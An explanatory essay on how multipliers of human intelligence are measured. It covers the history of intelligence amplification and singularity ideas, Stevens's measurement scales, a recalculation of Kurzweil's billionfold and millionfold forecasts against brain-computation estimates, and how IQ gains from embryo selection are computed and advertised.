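# Measuring the amplification of human intelligence, and what the measures do to singularity forecasts

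## What it means to multiply human intelligence

Intelligence amplification is any increase in what a person or group can do mentally. It can come from tools such as writing, the abacus and search engines, from drugs such as stimulants, or from biological methods such as selecting embryos for higher intelligence. Forecasters, psychologists, economists and AI developers often express the increase as a multiplier, which is the amplified quantity divided by the same quantity at some baseline, such as the same person without the tool. Their multipliers range from about 1.2 to a billion. Multipliers that far apart usually measure different things, and understanding what each one measures takes some history and a little measurement theory.

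The idea developed alongside the first computers. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) noted that people had used physical power far beyond that of their own muscles for over a century, and argued that machines could surpass the brain by as much. For Ashby, solving a problem meant selecting the right item from a set of possible answers, and a machine can sift more candidates than its designer can. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, an encyclopedia entry on his idea, uses chess as an example. A computer whose programmer lists all the good moves plays no better than the programmer, but one that works out alternatives for itself and remembers which ones succeeded can overtake him. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people set goals and judge results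 while the computer does the routine work in between. He conceded that machines alone would probably outdo the partnership eventually, though this might take 10 years or 500. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962) sought to improve a whole system, consisting of a trained person together with tools, language and methods. He also recommended a feedback loop in which people go after the quickest gains first and use their added effectiveness to pursue the next ones.

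In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described machines taking over the design of better machines from people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

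Many writers have since questioned this argument, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes. One gap is that Good's premises are comparisons ("surpass", "better") and include no rates of improvement. Each generation of machines could improve on the last by a smaller step, or after a longer wait, which would satisfy the premises without necessarily producing an intelligence explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put amplified humans back into the story. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

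- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the natural human intellect.

The last two routes directly amplify human intelligence, and the network route also includes people. Vinge thought amplification was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the maximum score on any written intelligence test. If he was right, by 1993 such tests could no longer measure the intelligence of a person and computer working together, because a maximum score doesn't show how far the test-taker's ability exceeds what the test can measure. Vinge also said he would be surprised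 if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

### Two senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" was first used loosely in this subject. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann talking about accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge narrowed the term to the creation of superhuman intelligence, the point at which he thought our existing models of the world would stop working. Without such intelligence, he expected only an excess of new technology that nobody would properly absorb. The philosopher David Chalmers reports that people now often use the word for Good's intelligence explosion. None of these uses requires any quantity to become infinite.

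Mathematicians mean something stricter, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, adopts their sense: an observable quantity undergoes infinite change in a finite time. He quotes an argument of Yudkowsky's from 1996 that has this form. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those same computers take over the research at human pace. After two years their speed doubles. Two years' worth of research now takes them one year, so the next doubling comes after one year, the one after that in six months, then three, and so on. The waiting times add up to

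2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many doublings fit inside those four years. A smooth curve through the doublings has the formula 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the number of years since the start and the starting speed is 1. The curve reaches 40 times the starting speed at 3.9 years and 400 times at 3.99, and at four years it has no finite value at all.

Ordinary exponential growth stays finite at every date. A speed that doubles every two calendar years grows about a millionfold in forty years, but it never becomes infinite. Vinge's "exponential runaway" is therefore a singularity only in the loose sense. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but he thinks computers are so far from their physical limits that approaching them would still transform the world enough to look like one.

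In the example, computing speed goes to infinity, but Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence. He imagines a society of simulated people whose minds and surroundings run faster and faster together. The inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. Outside observers would see the same minds running faster. Although speed has exploded, it is hard to say that anyone has become more intelligent.

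### Five choices behind a multiplier

Anyone who publishes a multiplier has made at least five choices, often without stating them: what quantity to count, what baseline to compare it with, whose capacity to measure, over what period, and on what scale.

Engelbart's definition of increased capability shows how many quantities a multiplier could measure. He meant a mixture of understanding situations faster or better, gaining a useful understanding of situations that had been too complex, solving problems faster or better, and solving problems that had seemed insoluble. A multiplier for speed is easy to calculate by dividing the time the work takes without the tool by the time it takes with it. A multiplier for quality requires someone to grade the results first. Solving a previously insoluble problem has no multiplier, because the baseline is zero. Vinge drew a similar line between "weak"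 superhumanity, which is a human-like mind running faster, and "strong" superhumanity, which involves more than speed. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

The  multiplier a computer gives a thinker depends on what is measured, as Licklider's record of his own working hours in 1957 shows. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching, calculating, plotting graphs, instructing an assistant. If a computer had done all of that instantly, the remaining thought would have taken 15 per cent of the time, multiplying his working speed by about 6.7. For one task in the same study, the multiplier would have been in the thousands. Licklider had to compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, no two of which used the same measure of noise. Converting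 the data took several hours, and once the data were comparable he saw the answer in a few seconds. The soundness of his judgement would not have changed, so by that measure the multiplier is one. Licklider was his own only subject and hoped that he was not typical, so the 85 per cent is weak evidence about scientists in general, but anyone's diary would show a similar spread between the three measures. Measuring time would also miss any change in which problems he attempted, a choice he admitted had depended more on clerical feasibility than on intellectual capability.

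The baseline matters as much. Engelbart pointed out that a person with all our inborn capabilities, but without our background of knowledge and procedure, could not drive through traffic or request a book from a library. Any office worker is enormously amplified compared with that person, but the gain over the same worker with last year's software may be a few per cent. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they can describe the same history. If each year's tools yield a multiplier of 1.2 over the previous year's, then after ten years the multiplier over the original tools is about 6.2.

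It can be hard to tell whose capacity has grown. Licklider expected the contributions of person and machine to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could neatly separate them. Hutter writes that a technologically augmented brain might "explode", but that the artificial part would do the exploding and the biological brain would end up superfluous. Groups raise the same difficulty. Adding people to a society adds thinking hours and may bring more inventions per year without making any member cleverer, so the multiplier for a civilisation can be large even when the multiplier for each citizen is one. Hutter sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of its outcome. A tool that helps every member of a team may also do less for the team as a whole if the members spend their time waiting for one another.

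A multiplier also needs a time period. "Twofold" can mean a single doubling or a doubling every year, which comes to roughly a thousandfold in a decade. Engelbart planned for repeated gains, with each one reinvested in the search for the next. When minds run at different speeds, it also matters whose time the period is measured in. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would experience a subjective year in about half a minute of ordinary time.

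### Why "twice as intelligent" needs a true zero

The choice of scale is the least visible of the five. The psychologist S. S. Stevens addressed it in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured and failed to agree. Apart from bare labels, such as the numbers on football players' shirts, Stevens distinguished three kinds of scale, according to whether a person can put the things measured in order, find equal differences between them, or find equal ratios.

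| Scale | What the numbers fix | What one may do to every number without harm | Example | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Anything that preserves the order | Hardness of minerals | A is more than B |
| Interval | Order and differences | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Celsius temperature | A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D |
| Ratio | Order, differences and a true zero | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, absolute temperature | A is twice B |

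Temperature shows the difference between an interval scale and a ratio scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales because their zeros are arbitrary. Zero in Celsius is the freezing point of water, which is convenient, and zero in Fahrenheit is a different temperature. Equal differences remain equal when converted between the two scales. The steps from 10 to 20°C and from 20 to 30°C are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. Ratios change, however, because they depend on where zero is. A day at 20°C has twice the Celsius reading of a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same days are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. Ratios of temperature are meaningful only on a scale that starts at absolute zero, such as Kelvin. The two days are about 293 and 283 kelvins, so the warmer one is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

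Stevens wrote that psychologists assess intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and that they have no need to define zero intelligence. By his test, a scale is a ratio scale if adding a constant to every value spoils it. IQ scores fail this test because testers set the average at 100 by convention and could add 50 to every score without losing any information. A person who scores 150 now has "twice" the IQ of a person who scores 75, but after the change their scores would be 200 and 125, a ratio of 1.6. It is also somewhat uncertain whether the steps between IQ scores are equal. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 classification in which Stevens listed standard scores, which include IQ, under interval scales with a question mark.

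Any test that ranks people consistently is enough to say that one person is more intelligent than another. Saying "twice as intelligent" also requires a zero that is not set by convention and a procedure for telling when two ratios of intelligence are equal. Such procedures exist for some mental quantities. Stevens's own example is loudness. He and others asked listeners to judge the loudness ratios between pairs of tones, then built a scale from the answers. IQ tests include no such procedure.

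Statisticians have argued over Stevens's scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply it ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that psychologists often learn something from averaging ordinal scores, although his scheme strictly forbids it. The point about zero holds however that dispute ends, because it is arithmetic. If an arbitrary constant can be added to every score, the ratio between two scores depends on that constant.

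Time, money, computations and finished pieces of work have true zeros, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another. Most multipliers on human intelligence are multipliers on one of these quantities. The size of a multiplier still depends on the unit chosen, as Ashby's quantity, the power to select, shows. A machine that finds the right answer among a million candidates handles a thousand times as many as one that finds it among a thousand. Measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out the answer, the same improvement is twofold, from about 10 to about 20.

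People talk about amplifying human intelligence in several senses. AI developers and forecasters ask when AI will make research advance twice as fast. Writers on genetic selection estimate how many IQ points it could add to a child. The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts a millionfold expansion of human intelligence.

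## Kurzweil's billionfold and millionfold forecasts

Kurzweil has given two very different multipliers for 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that the machine intelligence created in that year alone would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to extend their own minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. He calls the event the Singularity in both books, in the loose sense of the word. Both forecasts are based on calculations per second. That quantity has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful, but they may not be ratios of intelligence.

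### The 2005 calculation

Kurzweil first estimated how many calculations per second a computer would need to do what a human brain does. One estimate, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, starts with a thin layer of the retina that detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. A computer needs roughly a hundred instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the nerve cells in that layer, so scaling by weight gives about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Models of hearing and of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He then multiplied by ten billion people, a generous rounding up of the population at the time, to get 10²⁶ for all of humanity.

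AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the rest of the argument from the book. The result depends on how much computation $1,000 will buy and how much the world will spend on computation each year. Kurzweil put yearly spending at over $100 billion in 2005 and expected it to reach $1 trillion by 2030.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
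| Thousand-dollar purchases in a year ($1 trillion in all) | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New calculations per second each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains (10²⁶) | 1 | 1 billion |

In the mid-2040s column, $1,000 buys as much computation as all of humanity's brains perform, so the billionfold multiplier equals the number of $1,000 purchases in a year. If the world spent ten times as much on the same machines, the multiplier would be ten billion.

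AI Impacts objects that the calculation compares one year's production of hardware with a standing population of brains, when it should count all the machines in use. But it expects a year's production and the total in use to be fairly similar if hardware lasts only a few years, and a quick calculation supports this. If spending is steady and a dollar buys twice as much computation every sixteen months, older machines are so much weaker that all the machines ever built have only about two and a half times the computing power of the latest year's output, which hardly matters beside a factor of a billion.

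The choice of threshold matters more. On Kurzweil's figures, by the early 2030s each year's new machines match all living human brains combined. He judged that this expansion of intelligence would not be profound enough to count as the Singularity, but that one a billion times larger would be. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the first level would not be disruptive if the second is, and suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened. Using a billion instead of one as the threshold moves the date by more than a decade, and the hardware figures are no basis for choosing between them.

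### The price of computing since 2005

Kurzweil credited a personal computer of 2005 with a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. Reaching 10²⁶ for $1,000 by 2045 would take about 56 doublings in forty years, an average of one every eight and a half months. In the Big Think interview *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he forecast that, because the growth rate is itself rising, information technologies would become a million times more powerful within 20 years and a billion times within 25. The first twenty doublings would take a year each, and the next ten would take six months each.

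So far, prices have fallen more slowly than that. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, which agrees with the sixteen-month doubling time he gives a few pages later. He also reports a 2.8 billion-fold gain between 1969 and 2016, or a doubling every eighteen months. The pace has quickened a little over half a century, but it is about half of what the 2045 figure requires. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. Twenty years at the sixteen-month pace is fifteen doublings, which from 10⁹ gives about 3 × 10¹³, roughly one three-hundredth of his forecast.

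Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". This is defensible if the schedule refers to what AI can do. Since 1999 he has predicted that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse by text indistinguishably from a person. Many observers once thought this would never happen, and he notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus had come to agree with his date by May 2022. But he derived his billionfold forecast from computation per dollar, and on that measure the world is well behind his 2005 schedule.

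Kurzweil's formula can be rerun at the newer rate. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a chip that performed about 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost about $10,000, which is 10¹³ per $1,000. If that figure doubled every sixteen months from 2020, $1,000 would buy about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2045, and a trillion dollars would buy about 40 times the computation of all human brains. Starting from Kurzweil's personal computer of 2005 gives about 10 times. If spending stayed at a trillion dollars a year, the billionfold level would arrive in the late 2070s. Spending the world's yearly output, roughly a hundred trillion dollars, would raise the 2045 multiplier only to about 4,000.

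This extrapolation could also fail. Comparisons between chips are rough because their arithmetic differs in precision, and a new kind of hardware could break the trend. But the original multiplier depended on an acceleration in price-performance that Kurzweil's later figures don't show.

### A billion or a million

Kurzweil has given other billionfold figures in interviews. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared a mobile phone with the computer he had shared as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computation per dollar, and he expected another billionfold gain within 25 years. This multiplier compares computers with earlier computers, not with human brains. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him on a third version, in which people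 "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. Elsewhere in the 2005 book, he wrote of an expansion "by a factor of trillions".

The baseline in *The Singularity is Nearer* is a person's own biological brain. Kurzweil expects people to augment themselves with "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". He thinks that in the 2030s they will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects the nonbiological parts of their minds to provide thousands of times more cognitive capacity than the biological parts by then, and millions of times more by 2045. He gives both figures in the first chapter without deriving them there. Within a few pages he also moves from "computational power" to "cognitive capacity" to "intelligence"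 without explaining how much of one produces how much of another.

Kurzweil's switch from humanity to the individual does not explain the thousandfold drop from a billion to a million. Sharing the 2005 forecast's 10³⁵ calculations per second among ten billion people gives each person 10²⁵, which is a billion times the 10¹⁶ of one brain. The ratio is unchanged because the machines and the brains are both divided by the same population.

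Other changes could also close the gap. The 2005 book gives a higher estimate for the brain, 10¹⁹, for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a particular person's memories and personality. By that estimate, each person's share would be exactly a million brains. Or people might attach only a thousandth of the world's new computation to their own minds and use the rest for things like running factories and forecasting the weather. The millionfold figure may also be an extrapolation from "thousands" using the slower price trend. At sixteen months per doubling, the ten doublings from thousands to millions take a little over thirteen years, about the interval between the early 2030s and 2045. That would still not explain the "thousands". All of this is guesswork about how Kurzweil arrived at the number.

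### How much computation a brain needs

Every version of the forecast that includes people involves dividing by an estimate of the brain's computing speed, and Kurzweil has used more than one. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, which would halve the multiplier.

Carlsmith made a much fuller attempt, consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. The second takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina. The third sets an upper limit based on the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase information. The fourth, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, is based on how much information the brain's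 parts send one another.

He counts floating-point operations, basic arithmetic steps on numbers with a movable decimal point. Using his favoured method, he estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ a second would be enough. Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. He warns that these figures are rough and the science is unsettled. He is a philosopher by training, and he suspects the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

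The table below keeps Kurzweil's 10³⁵ calculations per second for 2045 and his population of ten billion, and changes only the brain estimate. The last column shows how far the date of reaching the billionfold level would move if computation per dollar doubled every sixteen months.

| Calculations per second for one brain | Where the figure comes from | Multiplier in 2045 | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
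| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 1 trillion | 13 years earlier |
| 10¹⁴ | Retina and hearing estimates in Kurzweil's 2005 book | 100 billion | 9 years earlier |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough, for Carlsmith | 10 billion | 4 years earlier |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's choice in 2005 | 1 billion | None |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's range | 100 million | 4 years later |
| 10¹⁸ | A hundred times Kurzweil's choice | 10 million | 9 years later |
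| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil's figure for copying a personality | 1 million | 13 years later |
| 10²¹ | Under 10 per cent chance of needing more, for Carlsmith | 10,000 | 22 years later |

An error in the brain estimate changes the multiplier by the same factor. It affects the date much less, because between six and seven doublings make up a factor of 100. Kurzweil defended his forecast on this basis in 2005, writing that if his brain estimate were too low by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and that an error of a billion would delay it by about twenty-one years. Those delays assume doublings every eight to ten months. If doubling takes sixteen months, the thousandfold error delays the Singularity by thirteen years and the billionfold error by forty. His defence of the date still holds in a weaker form, but it does not apply to the multiplier. If the brain's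 capacity is uncertain by a factor of 10,000, the multiplier is at least as uncertain.

Whether the millionfold gain Kurzweil forecasts is affordable also depends on the brain estimate. At the 2045 price from the sixteen-month trend, a million brains' worth of hardware would cost about $2.3 million per person if a brain needs 10¹⁶, and about $230,000 if it needs 10¹⁵. A rich individual could buy that, but buying it for ten billion people would take more than twenty years of the world's present output, even at the lower price. A millionfold gain in computation is much more plausible for some individuals than for everyone, although people who share machines and use them only occasionally would need less hardware.

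Using the brain as a unit raises a deeper difficulty. Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough for a machine to perform tasks as well as a brain, and he stresses that this is not an amount uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. The most efficient way to do those tasks may be quite unlike the brain's and need far less computation. He also assumes enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep the arithmetic units busy, which real machines often lack. "A million brains" of computation therefore means a million times the amount that would probably be enough to match one brain's performance, given the right software.

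### Faster thinking and better thinking

The largest omission in Kurzweil's calculation is the right software. He acknowledged in the 2005 book that hardware capacity was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected engineers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. His evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts replies that Kurzweil never measures the resulting software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so nobody can tell whether the software would be ready in time. It also rejects his inference that machines would be better than people overall because they remember accurately and can run at full capacity all day, since a machine can have some advantages without being better overall.

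In the neural networks that now dominate AI, making the software also takes computation. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer that could run a brain-like program might therefore be far too small to produce one. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent statements, Kurzweil says the overall gain is "hardware times software". Multiplying the two is reasonable for a particular task, because better software lets the same machine accomplish more. But to turn the multiplier of 40 back into a billion, software would have to become about 25 million times more efficient, by some measure that applied to thinking in general.

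Kurzweil's own book contains an example of computation without intelligence. He estimated that the atoms in a one-kilogram rock go through about 10⁴² changes of state per second, which is ten million billion times his figure for all human brains. The rock does nothing useful because its activity has no organisation. He concluded that one should count only useful computation, and only as much as the simplest method of getting the same result needs. He applied this rule to the brain when he preferred 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹, but in his forecast for 2045 he counted the machines at full capacity.

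Hutter raises a problem that would remain even if all the software worked. Suppose his simulated society, in which people and surroundings speed up together, runs a million times faster than ours. Its inhabitants live through some 2,700 years in one of our days, making the same discoveries and the same mistakes in the same order as before. Their output per day of our time grows a millionfold without any improvement in their decisions. Writers on AI call a mind that is human in everything but its speed a speed superintelligence, and a multiplier on computation describes this kind of amplification best.

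Hutter also considers what happens when only the thinker speeds up. It has more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it has to wait for new information. A thinker running at a million times human speed experiences a wait of almost four months when a colleague takes ten seconds to answer a question, and over a thousand years when a laboratory culture grows overnight. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what extra thought can extract from limited information. If only the environment speeds up, the thinker gets more information per action but has less time to reason about it. He expects better-informed decisions until the thinker can no longer process what comes in.

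Kurzweil's 10³⁵ calculations per second could run a billion humanities at ordinary speed, one humanity a billion times faster, or one humanity whose members each have a billion times as much brain. His multiplier is the same in all three cases, although the first gives more thinkers, the second gives faster ones, and only the third clearly changes what a person can think.

Kurzweil wants the third. In a 2013 Fortune interview, *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he said that adults have filled up their neocortex and must keep forgetting things to make room for new ones, and that more neocortex would bring a qualitative change as well as faster computation. In the 2024 book he adds that extra layers of neocortex would allow far more complex and abstract thought. Hutter's objection would not apply, because such a mind would do more than repeat ordinary human thoughts at high speed. But the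 number would also lose its meaning, because the baseline for thoughts that no unaided person could have is zero.

### Computation as a measurable input

Kurzweil's best reply is that computation is a necessary input to intelligence and, unlike intelligence, has a trend anyone can measure. The 2024 book charts computation per dollar from 1939 to 2023, and the curve is roughly straight on a logarithmic scale. Few forecasters of AI have had such a long series to work from. The argument is weaker for the many other technologies to which *The Singularity Is Near* extended it. The *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he picked trends that fit his law of accelerating returns and left out plenty that violate it. The computing series does not depend on those other trends.

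Hutter concedes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, because many AI programs produce better answers the longer they run, so more computation can improve decisions as well as speed them up. Given unlimited computation, some programs reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined problems such as planning, but he says that in more realistic problems that require learning, their performance levels off below the best possible.

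The history of neural networks is the strongest evidence for Kurzweil's view. As a student he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network called the Perceptron. It could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him in 1964 that stacking many layers of such networks would fix this, though Rosenblatt had not yet tried it. Kurzweil recounts that many-layered networks long needed more computing power and data than anyone could practically supply, and took off only in the mid-2010s, when hardware had become cheap enough. Someone tracking the price of computation would have had a better chance of predicting that date than someone following only the ideas.

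The same episode also shows that the price of computation is a poor guide to the size of the result. Between 1969, when a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert cut off most funding for neural networks, and 2016, computation per dollar rose by a factor of 2.8 billion, according to Kurzweil. This exceeds the multiplier he later chose to mark the Singularity, and it made possible programs that could not have been run in 1969. But nobody would conclude that people, or even their computers, were 2.8 billion times more intelligent in 2016.

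## IQ gains from genetic selection and drugs

IQ is measured by testing people, so it seems closer than a count of calculations to the intelligence that forecasters want to multiply. Companies already sell expected IQ gains to parents choosing among embryos, and researchers have measured how stimulants affect test scores. These gains are small enough to check. The meaning of a one-point gain depends on how testers construct the score.

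### How an IQ score is made

The publisher of an IQ test first gives it to a norm group, typically a couple of thousand people who resemble the general population. It then ranks a test taker's raw score, such as the number of correct answers, against the scores of people of the same age in that group. The publisher converts this rank to an IQ score using a bell-shaped (normal) curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. Someone who beats half of their age group scores 100, while beating 84 per cent gives a score of 115 and beating 97.7 per cent gives 130.

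About one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or higher on a test with a standard deviation of 15. The score measures a person's rank, not how much intelligence they have. Some publishers have used a standard deviation of 24, and on their tests a person with an IQ of 150 would score 180, which is 1.8 times the average instead of 1.5, even though their rank is the same.

The word "quotient" encourages the mistake, because early IQs were ratios. Testers divided a child's mental age (the age at which an average child does equally well) by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like an average fifteen-year-old scored 150. This ratio of ages made little sense for adults, whose test performance does not keep rising with age.

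Very high scores are also hard to measure because norm groups include few or no people who reach them. A norm group of 2,000 people will probably contain about one person at 150 and nobody at 170. On the normal curve, 190 corresponds to one person in a billion and 200 to one in 76 billion, which is about nine times the world's population. A commenter on *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions that the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak cited a tested IQ above 200. The old ratio of mental age to actual age could produce such a number, since a six-year-old who performs like a twelve-year-old scores 200. A modern tester could only get it by extending the curve far beyond the scores of anyone in the norm group.

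### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Doctors performing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often create several embryos and must choose which to implant. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out what parents would gain by choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. The prediction comes from a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The gain depends on how many embryos there are and how well the score predicts:

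gain = *k* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *R*² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score predicts, and *k* is how far the best of *n* random draws from a normal curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. *R*² is halved because the embryos are siblings, and genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains.

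Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among the embryos. A score that predicted half of all variation in IQ would give this spread. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that the two simulated ten million couples and found an average gain of 11.5 points from picking the best of ten embryos and 4.2 points from picking the best of two.

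The same blogger checks the smaller figure with coins in *My simulated sister is smarter than me* (2016). Each embryo gets four coin tosses, and each head counts as 7.5 points. The number of heads has a standard deviation of one, so the scores have the right standard deviation, 7.5 points. Two embryos then differ by 8.2 points on average, which puts the better one 4.1 points above their midpoint. This gain is an average over many couples. A quarter of the time, both embryos are below what their parents should expect, and choosing the better one only limits the shortfall.

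The table applies the formula to three scores. The first has the accuracy that Shulman and Bostrom assumed. The second predicts 19 per cent of the variation, the figure that the screening company Nucleus Genomics claims for its product. The third predicts 4 per cent, about what scores could predict in the late 2010s.

| Embryos | *k* | Gain at 50 per cent | Gain at 19 per cent | Gain at 4 per cent |
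|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.6 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.0 | 6.9 |

Selecting the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only about doubles the IQ gain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, explains that the chance of the next embryo being the best so far falls from one in ten after ten embryos to one in a thousand after a thousand, when any improvement is likely to be tiny. IVF patients typically have about five embryos.

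### Advertised and validated gains

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, genetic data could predict only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation in intelligence, according to the studies listed in *SRG 4*. Even at 2 per cent, choosing from ten embryos would have added little more than two IQ points. A 2019 study in *Cell* put the gain at about 2.5 points for five embryos and 3 for ten.

Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the founder of Nucleus advertised a much larger gain, 14 points, in September 2026. The company's white paper shows that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't screen would get an average embryo, and the white paper puts the gain over that baseline at about 7 points. Shulman and Bostrom's gain of 11.5 points would likewise double to 23 if measured from the lowest-scoring embryo.

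The 7-point figure has better evidence behind it than the advertisement suggests, though the evidence is indirect. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Testing on siblings matters because a polygenic score can pick up the effects of ancestry and home environment, which sibling embryos share. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, notes that these shared effects make scores worse at predicting differences between siblings, mostly for cognitive and behavioural traits.

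The "IQ" in this research is the Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.6. Nucleus adjusted for this unreliability to reach its figure of 19 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable if the inconsistency is random, since an embryo's genes affect ability, not luck on the day. Without the adjustment, the genetic score would predict about 11 per cent of the variation in test results, and the gain from selecting among ten embryos would be about 5.5 points.

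An average gain is also a poor guide to any particular choice. If a score explained 19 per cent of the variance in ability, the higher-scoring of two embryos would be the more able about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not yet use it.

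Losses during IVF reduce the gain further, because the best embryo may not survive freezing, may not implant or may be miscarried. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016, but only 0.39 and 0.68 points after modelling these losses in two real groups of patients. *PEStimate*, a newer model of embryo screening for disease, found that earlier work had overestimated the benefits by ignoring failed implantation.

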